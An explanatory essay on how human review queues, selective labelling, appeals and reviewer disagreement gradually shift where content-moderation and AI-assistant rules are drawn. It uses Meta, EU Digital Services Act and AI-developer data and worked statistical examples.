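# How human review queues gradually reshape the rules an AI system is held to

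## How a reviewed case becomes a rule

A human review queue is a list of cases that an automated system, a user or a colleague has sent to people for a decision. Social media companies use these queues for posts that may break their rules. Developers of AI assistants also collect human judgements on what their models should and should not do. Both kinds of judgement also affect later cases. Engineers train later versions of the system on them, policy staff reword the rules in response, and some systems look up old decisions when a similar case comes in.

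The rules guide reviewers' decisions, and those decisions then change the rules, even if nobody intends it. By settling one case at a time, reviewers can leave a company with a stricter or looser rule than the one it wrote down, and the company may not notice.

### One request, followed through

In an invented case, a man tells an AI assistant that he has lost the key to a storage unit he rents. He names the make of the padlock and asks how to open it without the key. He is probably telling the truth, but a burglar could send the same message.

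Before the assistant replies, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) scores the request's severity from 0, for harmless, to 100, for the worst things the company has rules about. The padlock request scores 58. Suppose the company's rules on break-ins in practice restrict everything above 60 and allow everything below it. This threshold is called the line, and raising it makes the system more permissive. At 58, the request is just below the line, so the system allows it, but no classifier is accurate to two points. This is a near-line case, meaning one close enough to the line that competent reviewers may disagree about it.

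So the system escalates the case, which means sending it to a person. (Reviewers also escalate cases when they pass them to someone more senior.) A chat reply has to go out within seconds, so the man gets a cautious answer telling him to ring the site manager or a locksmith, and a copy of the exchange goes into the queue. The reviewer's decision will come too late for him and can only affect people who ask later.

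The next morning a reviewer opens the case. Her guidelines tell her to restrict instructions that would mainly help someone get into property without permission, and the word "mainly" means she has to use her own judgment. She finds the story believable and marks the case "allow". That mark is a label, a reviewer's recorded decision that the company can use to train or test a model.

Some weeks later, a new version of the assistant explains how to open the same kind of padlock to a different user, who never mentioned a storage unit. The reviewer had made a decision only about a man who had lost his key.

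A single scale from 0 to 100 lets us describe a change in a rule as a shift in where the line sits, say from 60 to 63. The scale is a simplification, because requests differ in who is likely to be asking, how much damage the answer could do and how easily the same information can be found elsewhere. An assistant can also answer in part, whereas a moderator mostly has to leave a post up or take it down.

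### From one decision to a general rule

The reviewer's "allow" can reach that later user by three routes: retraining, a change to the policy text, and storage as a precedent.

In retraining, engineers collect the labels and adjust the model until its outputs fit them as closely as possible. The model need not keep the padlock case as a case. It picks up whatever pattern best fits the whole pile of labels and applies that pattern to requests no reviewer ever saw. A one-line formula, far simpler than a real language model, is enough to show where the line sits in all this. Let *s* be the severity of a request and let the model restrict it with probability

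$P = 1 / (1 + e^{-(s-L)/w})$

Here *L* is the line, the severity at which the model is equally likely to restrict or allow a request, and *w* sets how gradually it shifts from allowing to restricting as severity rises. Training sets *L* and *w* to the values that make the recorded labels most probable. With *L* at 60 and *w* at 4, the model restricts a request of severity 62 about 62 percent of the time. If reviewers have allowed most of the requests that scored between 60 and 63, the best-fitting *L* rises to somewhere near 63 without anyone entering that number. The model then restricts the same request only about 44 percent of the time.

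Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. The reviewers also mark which policy a piece of content violates. Meta calls this arrangement a "human-technology feedback loop" in *How technology helps prioritize review*. AI assistants are usually trained on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and intended to use it as guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who do this work. The Spec would then influence the model partly through how trainers interpreted it.

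Changing the text is more direct. A policy writer notices that padlock cases nearly always end in "allow" and adds a sentence to the guidelines saying that questions about opening one's own locks should be treated as ordinary. If the model receives the guidelines in its prompt, the instructions that accompany each request, the new sentence takes effect the same day for everybody. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that such edits at the company are usually prompted by public feedback, new products, changes in higher-level safety policy, and patterns that staff notice during development and testing, including wording that reasonable readers interpret differently. That last item comes very close to describing near-line cases. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 members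 of the public reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The studies led to some changes in the Spec, even though the participants were not yet a representative group.

A company can store a reviewed case as a precedent without retraining the model or adding a sentence to the written rules. It files the padlock case with its outcome, and when a similar request arrives, the system finds the old case and uses it to settle the new one. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms use language models against online abuse, describes one such system, LLM-Sentry, which detects jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases and keep adding to its collection of malicious and benign prompts, and each addition changes what the system catches without any retraining.

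The Model Spec includes short examples that fall somewhere between rules and precedents. They usually show one compliant and one non-compliant reply, often to a hard request near an important decision boundary. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply helps with the plan, while the non-compliant one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI compares the arrangement to a written constitution that needs rulings on messy cases to fill it out.

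The routes differ in how easily people can see that a rule has changed. Editing a guideline requires someone to write a sentence that colleagues can read and object to. A new precedent is one more entry in a long file. Retraining leaves a large set of labels and a model that behaves a little differently, so anyone who wants to know whether the standard has changed has to measure the model's behavior.

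### Written policy, trained policy and drift

The written policy is the rules as worded in guidelines, a specification, a constitution or a prompt, and the trained policy is the rules as the model applies them after training. In the padlock example, the written line stayed at 60 while the trained line moved to 63, so a person who read only the guidelines would have seen no change.

AI developers acknowledge that a model's behaviour can differ from its written rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, warns in its preface that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models may not follow its Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec, can accidentally teach something contrary to it, and cannot cover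 every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

Policy drift is movement of the line that nobody decided on. Lag is not drift, because somebody chose the new position and the model has yet to catch up. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so some mismatch between the Spec and the model is normal. A deliberate change is not drift either, however large. One example is Meta's choice to concentrate proactive enforcement (searching for violations before anyone reports them) on illegal and the most severe content (Meta, 2026). People who dislike that choice know who made it, whereas with drift there is nobody to ask. Drift can make a rule stricter or more permissive, and might by luck produce a better rule than the written one.

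Some changes are harder to classify. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and fixes the mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is a decision that a broad set of staff from different departments must approve. But if the Spec is changed to match the behaviour, the staff are deciding whether to accept behaviour that training had already produced. A series of small clarifications is hard to classify for a similar reason, because people may approve each one without ever considering their combined effect.

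OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the text and a good reason to publish it, but publishing constrains the trained policy less, because that can change while the text stays the same. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic may also give Claude narrower guidelines, for instance on where to draw lines on medical, legal or psychological advice if Claude is being too conservative, and that it may use some of these mainly in training without publishing them widely. The guidelines must be explicable by the constitution's principles, and Anthropic undertakes to revise the constitution where the two conflict. Still, a user who notices that Claude has become freer with medical advice cannot tell from the constitution alone whether Anthropic wrote a guideline or Claude's behavior drifted without one.

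### Meta's review teams

Meta has published a fairly detailed description of its review queue. Some of the reviewers are Meta employees who also have other duties, and others work for outside companies. Meta's figures are now old, but in January 2022 it reported more than 15,000 outside reviewers, working around the clock at more than 20 sites and in more than 50 languages.

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge one by one. Posts with nudity can go to a reviewer anywhere, because judging them takes no knowledge of the language, but a post that may be bullying goes to people with the right language and subject knowledge, since much depends on how the people involved know each other. For Mexican content, Meta hires Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain. Reviewers who need help can escalate to specialists on the company's Global Operations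 or Content Policy teams. They can also search the rules on screen and use a tool that highlights slurs for the region. According to Meta, pop-up notes define certain words and suggest how they should affect the decision. Reviewers also get regular coaching and policy updates. Two reviewers may therefore agree partly because they have read the same pop-up note.

Software decides which cases reach human reviewers and in what order. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove content automatically when a violation is nearly certain and ranks less certain cases for the review teams. As a result, reviewers mostly label hard cases.

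The arrangement is changing quickly. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI systems. By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and the human share might fall by more than 90 percent for some types of content, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), an Argentine technology article, adds that the models learn from moderators' past decisions, which Meta loses as a resource when it gives up human moderation. Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that in November Meta employees complained to the Guardian of "skeleton teams", some at half their former size. Meta replied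 that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations.

Counting mistakes requires a standard for what is correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing the AI's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the 13 percent figure comes from the same kind of comparison, it measures agreement with a small group of experts, so where that group draws the line now matters a great deal.

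Meta also stresses that it is changing only enforcement, not its Community Standards, which are the written policy. In that situation, the trained policy can change without anyone noticing. Kath and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Zhang in which some older language models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few messages as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. The direction of the error held across datasets and prompts. These models are several generations out of date, so their results can't be used to estimate Meta's error rates. But the comparison shows that changing the labeller can shift the line between abusive and acceptable messages even when the task stays the same. None of these accounts shows whether that line has shifted at Meta.

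### What AI developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic describe using expert advice and human feedback, but neither describes a review queue in as much detail as Meta does. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a set of test prompts. The company had made them using model output and expert human review, and planned to add cases from real use. A hard case can therefore become part of the test that later models have to pass. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions feedback on the draft from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It also describes how Claude, in place of a human labeller, uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on the results.

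The most useful evidence about drift in an AI assistant would be a record of one developer's own queue over several years, showing the cases people saw, the labels they gave and how the line moved from one model to the next. These OpenAI and Anthropic documents contain no such record. OpenAI does publish a chart showing that successive models comply better with the Model Spec, but it is based on test scenarios, and OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement arises because it measured older models against newer policies. Such a chart measures how closely a model's behavior matches the text, so it cannot by itself show whether both have moved together.

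Most of the measured evidence therefore comes from other fields. Content moderation is the closest because it has the same loop of scores, queues and labels, although moderators judge what users post, while an AI assistant's reviewers judge what a model should answer. Research on data annotation, the paid work of labelling examples for training, covers how labellers disagree and how their disagreement affects the model. Medicine has studies of experts who see a machine's suggestion before they decide, psychology has experiments on how earlier cases shift a person's standard, and law has a long history of single rulings becoming rules. Evidence from these fields can establish that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect. The size of the effect on an AI assistant's rules is much less certain because the reviewers, cases and training methods all differ.

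## Which cases reach reviewers

The padlock request reached a reviewer because a classifier scored it 58, just under the threshold of 60. If it had scored 30, the man would have received his instructions immediately, and nobody at the company would have read the exchange. If it had scored 90, he would have been refused, and a reviewer would probably have seen the exchange only if he complained. The labels that later change the trained policy therefore come from a minority of cases that does not resemble the rest. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

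### Routes into the queue

Many systems escalate a case when the model is unsure, for instance when a language model splits its probability almost evenly between "violates" and "does not violate". This fills the queue with borderline cases and with material that is garbled, new or short of context. It never sends reviewers the model's confident mistakes, which can be numerous. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which of a language model's moderation decisions a person should check. One simple rule escalated a case when the model gave its preferred answer a low probability. In a test of Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 300 cases drawn from short videos, this rule sent 7 to a person. The model had got 45 wrong, so at least 38 errors went unreviewed. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model now, but the same will happen with any model whose confidence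 poorly predicts its mistakes.

A case may also go to a person because of its predicted harm and reach. Meta ranks content for review by severity (how likely it is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Posts involving terrorism or suicide and posts that are spreading fast go ahead of a mildly insulting comment with twelve readers. If reviewers always run out of time before reaching such comments, none of them ever gets a label. Severity and the likelihood of a violation have obvious counterparts in a private chat with an assistant, but virality doesn't.

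Meta adopted this ranking because reviewers had been spending the vast majority of their time on content that users reported, and too much of it was trivial or plainly within the rules. Many of their decisions were also of little use for training. The new ranking was a sensible fix, but it also changed which cases get labeled, and a different mix of cases can shift reviewers' own standards.

User reports over-represent whatever offends the people who happen to see it. A post that circulates only among people who like it may never be reported. The share of reports that lead to action also depends on who sends them, as Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows. The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires large platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions and to publish figures about them. In the first half of 2025, ordinary users sent Facebook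 about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and Meta removed or restricted content in response to about 19 percent. "Trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise, sent 401 notices, and Meta acted on 79 percent. (The true figure for flaggers is probably lower, because Meta left out 339 unsuccessful notices that it could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram.) A model's training data would therefore contain a much smaller proportion of violations if it came from ordinary users' notices than if it came from trusted flaggers'.

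The gap is worse with an AI assistant. A burglar who gets its help with a padlock has no reason to report the answer, and usually nobody else has seen it.

Appeals come only from people who feel wronged and think appealing is worth the trouble. On Facebook in the EU, there were about 23 complaints for every 100 removals for bullying and harassment, and fewer than 4 for every 100 removals for spam. Obvious mistakes also draw more appeals than subtle ones, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). Wrongly permitted content is appealed only if someone reports it and then contests the platform's decision to leave it up. When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user can often just reword it, which leaves no appeal to count.

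Staff escalation depends on front-line reviewers noticing that a case is hard, so specialists see many cases where the reviewer was unsure and very few where the reviewer confidently misread the guidelines. If a whole team misunderstands a rule in the same way, its members have no reason to escalate the cases they get wrong. Meta also draws random audit samples, which avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone doubting a decision or complaining about it.

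### Selective labels

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only by hiring her. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both examples to explain the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had known about a similar problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, their records will give a wrong estimate of how accurate the cheaper first test is.

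*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) puts the difficulty in symbols. Let *X* be everything the system records about a case, let *Y* be 1 if the right decision is to restrict it, and let *D* be 1 if somebody selected it for review. The company wants to know

$P(Y=1 \mid X)$

but a model trained on reviewed cases estimates

$P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$

The company wants to know how often requests about padlocks deserve a restriction, but its labels only measure how often the requests that somebody found odd enough to escalate deserve one. If those include most of the burglars, the model will learn to be too suspicious of locked-out tenants. The two rates match when *X*, the logged information, contains everything that affected both the selection and the right answer, and differ when the person selecting noticed something that isn't in the log.

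*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields where the problem occurs, along with medical testing, hiring and child welfare. Moderation is in one respect harder than lending. Whether a borrower repaid is a fact, but a reviewer's label is another judgement, so even the reviewed cases have no certain answer.

The selection can also reinforce itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when a language model should hand a question to busy human experts. The feedback arrives late and comes only from the questions it hands over. In such a setting, a system that stops escalating some type of request also stops collecting the evidence that could show the change was a mistake.

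### Weighting by the chance of review

Survey statisticians have a standard correction, which goes back to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by its chance of review. A case that had a 1-in-100 chance stands in for itself and for 99 similar cases that nobody read. If $y_i$ is 1 when the system got case *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is that case's chance of review, the estimated number of errors is

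$\hat{T} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$

Suppose a system handles 10,000 clear cases and 1,000 near-line cases, and makes 200 errors in each group. The company reviews 1 in 100 of the clear cases and half of the near-line ones. Assuming the reviewers make no mistakes, they find 2 errors among the 100 clear cases and 100 errors among the 500 near-line ones. The raw error rate in the queue is 102 out of 600, or 17 percent. With weights, each error from the clear cases counts 100 times and each error from the near-line cases counts twice, which gives 400 errors in 11,000 cases, or the true rate of 3.6 percent.

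The method works because a case with error value $y_i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the total with probability $\pi_i$, and so adds $y_i$ on average. When $\pi_i$ is zero, the case never enters the sum and its weight, $1/\pi_i$, is undefined. If the company in the example stops reviewing clear cases, it can still estimate 200 errors in the near-line group. But its labels contain no information about the other 10,000 cases, so the overall error rate could be anything from 1.8 to 93 percent. Nobody would believe the upper figure, but ruling it out requires information from outside the queue.

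The problem is milder when cases have a very small chance of review, but a single error can still change the estimate a lot. One more error among those 100 clear cases would have raised it from 400 to 500.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for a single exact estimate when only selected cases are labeled. The recorded information must account for the selection, and every kind of case must have a real chance of being selected. A company can meet both conditions for escalations that its own software makes, because it can set and record the probabilities. It can't do so for appeals, because users decide to appeal for reasons only they know, including whether the post really was a joke, and no log contains the probability that they will appeal.

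Researchers have proposed ways around the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on people selecting different cases, so one person may label a case that another would pass over. The paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and the method doesn't help with cases that nobody would have picked. The 2018 work on expert consistency uses the experts' unanimous prediction as the label when their agreement has left no outcome to observe. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but for a review queue it would mean assuming that everyone is right about the cases they all pass over, which is the assumption a company worried about drift would want to check.

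### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Court statistics have the same problem. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that we can learn much less than it seems from the share of trials that plaintiffs win, because most disputes settle and the ones that don't are unusual.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning, so she expects to gain $55,000 from a trial after costs. The defendant thinks she has a 60 percent chance, so he expects a trial to cost him $75,000. Any settlement between those two sums would leave both better off than they expect to be after a trial. A trial makes sense only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points, because their combined trial costs are 30 percent of the claim.

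Gaps that wide are rare in clear cases, because both lawyers can see who will win. They arise mostly in cases near the legal standard, where small differences in how the lawyers read the facts produce large differences in their forecasts. Trials therefore cluster around the standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them, wherever the standard is. If judges become friendlier to plaintiffs, defendants start settling the claims they would now lose, weaker claims take their place in court, and the win rate drifts back towards half. The 50 percent figure depends on the two sides having similar amounts at stake and fairly accurate forecasts.

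People consider the likely result when deciding whether to appeal a moderation decision, as they do with lawsuits. But the platform doesn't negotiate a settlement, appealing takes the user little effort, and only the user decides whether to do it, so there is no reason to expect half of appeals to succeed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wronged users appeal, as do 90 of the 900 whose posts were rightly removed, and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The overturn rate is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. Then the platform makes the appeal form longer, and only 40 wronged users and 10 others finish it. The overturn rate rises to 80 percent, even though the error rate is still 10 percent.

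Recent figures vary as this would suggest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's own measurement of how many of its removals worldwide were correct, whether or not anyone appealed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts users' appeals to the platforms and disputes that went on to independent settlement bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the results from one of those bodies, which handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms free of charge.

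| Decisions counted | Share wrong or reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All Facebook removals, worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | under 10% | Meta |
| Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram, EU, first half of 2025 | 4.1% | Meta |
| Complaints about removed Facebook posts, same half-year | 35% | Meta |
| Decisions appealed to all platforms over two years, EU | 30% | European Commission |
| Disputes closed by settlement bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% | European Commission |
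| Disputes where the Centre saw the content, year to March 2026 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

The rows cover different periods and places, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the rate tends to be higher when a dispute must pass through more stages before it is counted. A reader who mistook the last row for an error rate would conclude that the platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

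The rates vary just as much within a single source. When users complained about the removal of Facebook posts, Meta restored 94 percent of those removed for cybersecurity reasons and 12 percent of those removed as hateful conduct. At Appeals Centre Europe, the result depends partly on who brings the dispute. In reviewed disputes over content left up, the Centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84 percent of the group's cases and with the Polish association NEVER AGAIN in 64 percent of its cases. Platforms also influence which cases are reviewed, since the Centre can review only the content they send. In 72 percent of all its decisions, the Centre had no content to review and found for the user by default. Counting those defaults as reversals would raise its overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent. The extreme case is account suspensions, where the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 of more than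 5,000 eligible disputes.

Software bugs can also change the overturn rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, meaning content the system wrongly treated as violating. A burst of obviously wrong removals could fill an appeals queue with easy reversals and raise the overturn rate even if every reviewer kept applying the same standard.

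Appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrongful removals, Agarwal and colleagues at Meta argue in a theoretical paper. Each successful appeal identifies one wrongful removal, so the minimum holds however unrepresentative the people appealing may be. In their illustration, a platform makes a million removals, aims to get no more than 3 percent (30,000) wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. It has missed its target, and would have missed it even if a third of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

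The argument requires the appeal reviewer to see the same evidence as before and apply the same standard. A platform that restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt breaks the second condition. This matters for drift because appeal reviewers who have grown more lenient will produce the same rise in reversals as a classifier that has grown less accurate. If engineers assume the classifier is at fault and retrain it on the reversals, they will shift its standard to match the reviewers' more lenient one.

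### When only one side can appeal

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases near the line, 500 belong just below it and 500 just above. The system has sorted all of them correctly. Reviewers misjudge 20 percent of cases this close to the line, whichever side they belong on.

If all 1,000 go to review, the reviewers wrongly restrict 100 of the cases below the line and wrongly allow 100 of those above it. The errors pull the line in opposite directions and cancel. (They do make the trained model less decisive around the line, so they are not harmless.)

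Now suppose that users can appeal only against restrictions, so the 500 allowed cases are never reviewed. All 500 restricted users appeal, and reviewers wrongly reverse 100 of the restrictions. The training data now contains 100 errors, all of which push the line up. If the cases are spread evenly over severity scores from 55 to 65, fitting the logistic curve from the padlock example to these labels puts the line at about 61 instead of 60. The rule became more permissive even though every reviewer was as likely to err towards strictness as towards leniency.

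The imbalance remains when the system also makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly allows 50 of the cases that belong above the line and wrongly restricts 50 of those that belong below it. The 500 restricted cases that go to appeal now consist of 450 correct restrictions and 50 mistaken ones. Reviewers wrongly reverse 90 of the correct restrictions and rightly reverse 40 of the mistaken ones. Wrongly allowed cases rise from 50 to 140, while wrongly restricted cases fall from 50 to 10. Even the correct reversals add to the imbalance, because the wrongly allowed cases are never appealed. The overturn rate is 26 percent, although the system was wrong in 10 percent of cases.

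A queue that contains only answers reported as harmful has the opposite effect. Reviewers would wrongly restrict 100 of the 500 permitted cases, and the threshold for restricting an answer would fall.

Real platforms fall between these extremes. Under the EU law, people who report content can contest a decision to leave it up. Facebook received about 1.9 million such complaints in the first half of 2025, compared with 2.3 million from authors contesting removals. Meta restored 786,034 posts after authors complained and removed 190,252 after reporters did, so about four times as many corrections restored posts as removed them. Elsewhere, reporters make few valid appeals. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, records one successful appeal by a reporter in the second half of 2025, eight rejected ones and 144 that were not valid appeals.

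Facebook's own accuracy figures suggest that its automation misses far more violations than it wrongly flags. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the numbers that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96 percent, meaning that 96 of every 100 items its automation flagged were real violations, and a recall of 52 percent, meaning that the automation caught about half of all violations. Taken at face value, that is roughly 22 missed violations for each wrongful flag. The exact ratio is unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies in every platform's reporting and urge caution with all of it, YouTube's reported recall for user content was close to zero, and human reviewers presumably catch some of what the automation misses. But if complaints are a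 fair sample of mistakes, these figures are hard to reconcile with corrections that run four to one towards over-removal.

Unlike Facebook's internal complaints, independent disputes about the platform more often end in a finding that it should have removed content. Among the cases it could review, Appeals Centre Europe found against Facebook 329 times for leaving content up and 187 times for removing it. Campaign groups file many of the disputes over content left up, often in bulk. A model trained on the Centre's decisions would tend to become stricter, while one trained on Facebook's internal reversals would tend to become more permissive, even though both sets of corrections refer to Facebook's own rules. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and among the thousand-odd decided disputes from three of these groups, it knows of only a handful in which platforms carried out its decision.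 It therefore probably has little effect on where platforms draw the line.

None of these figures comes from an AI assistant, but they raise the question of whether an assistant's reviewers receive complaints about refusals and complaints about harmful answers in roughly the same proportion as the two mistakes occur.

### Learning when to escalate

Reviewers are expensive, so companies have good reason to escalate cases selectively. Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was correct. It used the language model's probabilities for each possible answer, its confidence as expressed in words, and two special answers for undecided cases, one for missing evidence and one for a rule that does not cover the case. When the predicted chance of a correct decision fell below a threshold, the case went to a person.

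The trained predictor worked well on a set of English texts. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the best of the simpler rules escalated 331 of roughly 900 cases, while the trained predictor escalated 148. The estimated combined cost of reviews and undetected mistakes fell from $132 to $38. On videos in twelve languages, the predictor produced clear savings for some models but none for Qwen3-14B or Llama. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse, because it raised their confidence without making that confidence more accurate. These are all older, mostly small models, and the savings might differ with current ones.

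A queue that costs less also sends fewer cases to reviewers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the videos, the predictor cut escalations from 90 to 20. The test set contained 45 wrong decisions, so at least 25 of them would never have received a human label. The cost formula also has no term for reviewers' mistakes, so it counts every wrong decision that reaches a person as caught.

That assumption is weakest for cases sent to review because the model is uncertain. If a frame is blurred, a transcript is missing or the guidelines do not cover the case, the reviewer faces the same problem as the model. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the rules to prompt policy updates or retraining, which at least avoids treating either as ordinary labelling work. Reviewers can resolve some cases that the model cannot. A local reviewer may immediately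 understand slang that the model misses, and Meta says its reviewers tend to do better than its technology on ambiguous and nuanced cases. But they may still be much less accurate on these cases than on easy ones.

In a plausible hypothetical, reviewers mislabel 2 percent of clear cases and 20 percent of cases near the line. A random batch of 1,000 cases, with 900 clear and 100 near the line, would contain about 38 wrong labels. A batch of 1,000 chosen for model uncertainty, with 200 clear and 800 near the line, would contain about 164. The share of wrong labels more than quadruples, even though the same reviewers are following the same guidelines.

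Engineers choose such batches anyway because labels on clear cases provide little information about where the line is. In the padlock model, with *w* at 4, a label on a case exactly at the line carries about 38 times as much information about the line's position as a label on a case 20 points away. Wrong labels near the line have as much influence as right ones. If the errors fall equally on both sides, they mostly waste effort and make the model less precise. But if reviewers share a leaning, a queue that selects uncertain cases collects labels where that leaning moves the line most.

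## How reviewers disagree, and what that does to a trained rule

Reviewers' mistakes near the line may cancel out or may move it, depending on the kind of mistake. If one reviewer allows the padlock request and a colleague restricts it, the reviewers disagree with each other. If the first reviewer restricts the same request a month later, she is inconsistent with herself. If the whole team reads the word "mainly" more loosely than the policy writer intended, they have a shared bias, and all of them would allow the request every time, which is wrong by the written standard.

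A company can measure disagreement between reviewers by giving two people the same case, and a single reviewer's inconsistency by giving that person the same case twice. Even researchers rarely take the second measurement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Neither measurement can reveal a bias that all the reviewers share, because reviewers who lean the same way every time agree both with each other and with themselves.

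### Agreeing with oneself

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran measured how consistently people label hate speech. They asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to mark 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not, and to mark the same texts again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed the attention checks repeated their own label 74.5 percent of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.49.

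Switching languages doesn't explain the low figure. When a text came back in the same language, people repeated their label 72.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than when the language changed. Individuals varied a great deal, from 91.6 percent down to 20. (Random clicking would give about 50 percent, so the person at 20 may simply have mixed up the answers in one of the rounds.)

If each person held a fixed view of each text and answered against it 15 percent of the time in each round, that would produce the overall result. A person's two answers match when both follow that view or both go against it, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

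The label that most participants chose was steadier, staying the same for 88.4 percent of the texts, with a kappa of 0.77. A steady label can still be wrong, and this one matched the labels that came with the dataset only 71.7 percent of the time.

The participants were given little more than a one-sentence definition of hate speech, because the researchers wanted their personal views. Reviewers with training and long guidelines should do better. But in their 2025 work, Abercrombie and colleagues found almost the same figure on quite different material. Sixteen Americans labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they labelled the items again two weeks later, they gave the same label 74.2 percent of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the result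 is a better guide to borderline cases than to everything a platform handles.

### Clinicians judging chatbot replies

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. The post doesn't give the mix of verdicts, which determines how far that agreement exceeds chance. If the clinicians called half the replies undesirable, chance would produce 50 percent agreement and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68 percent agreement and kappa would be at most 0.28.

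*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes. Depending on the quality, only 9 to 30 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters. Agreement may have been low partly because most of the replies were about equally good, leaving few differences for the raters to agree on.

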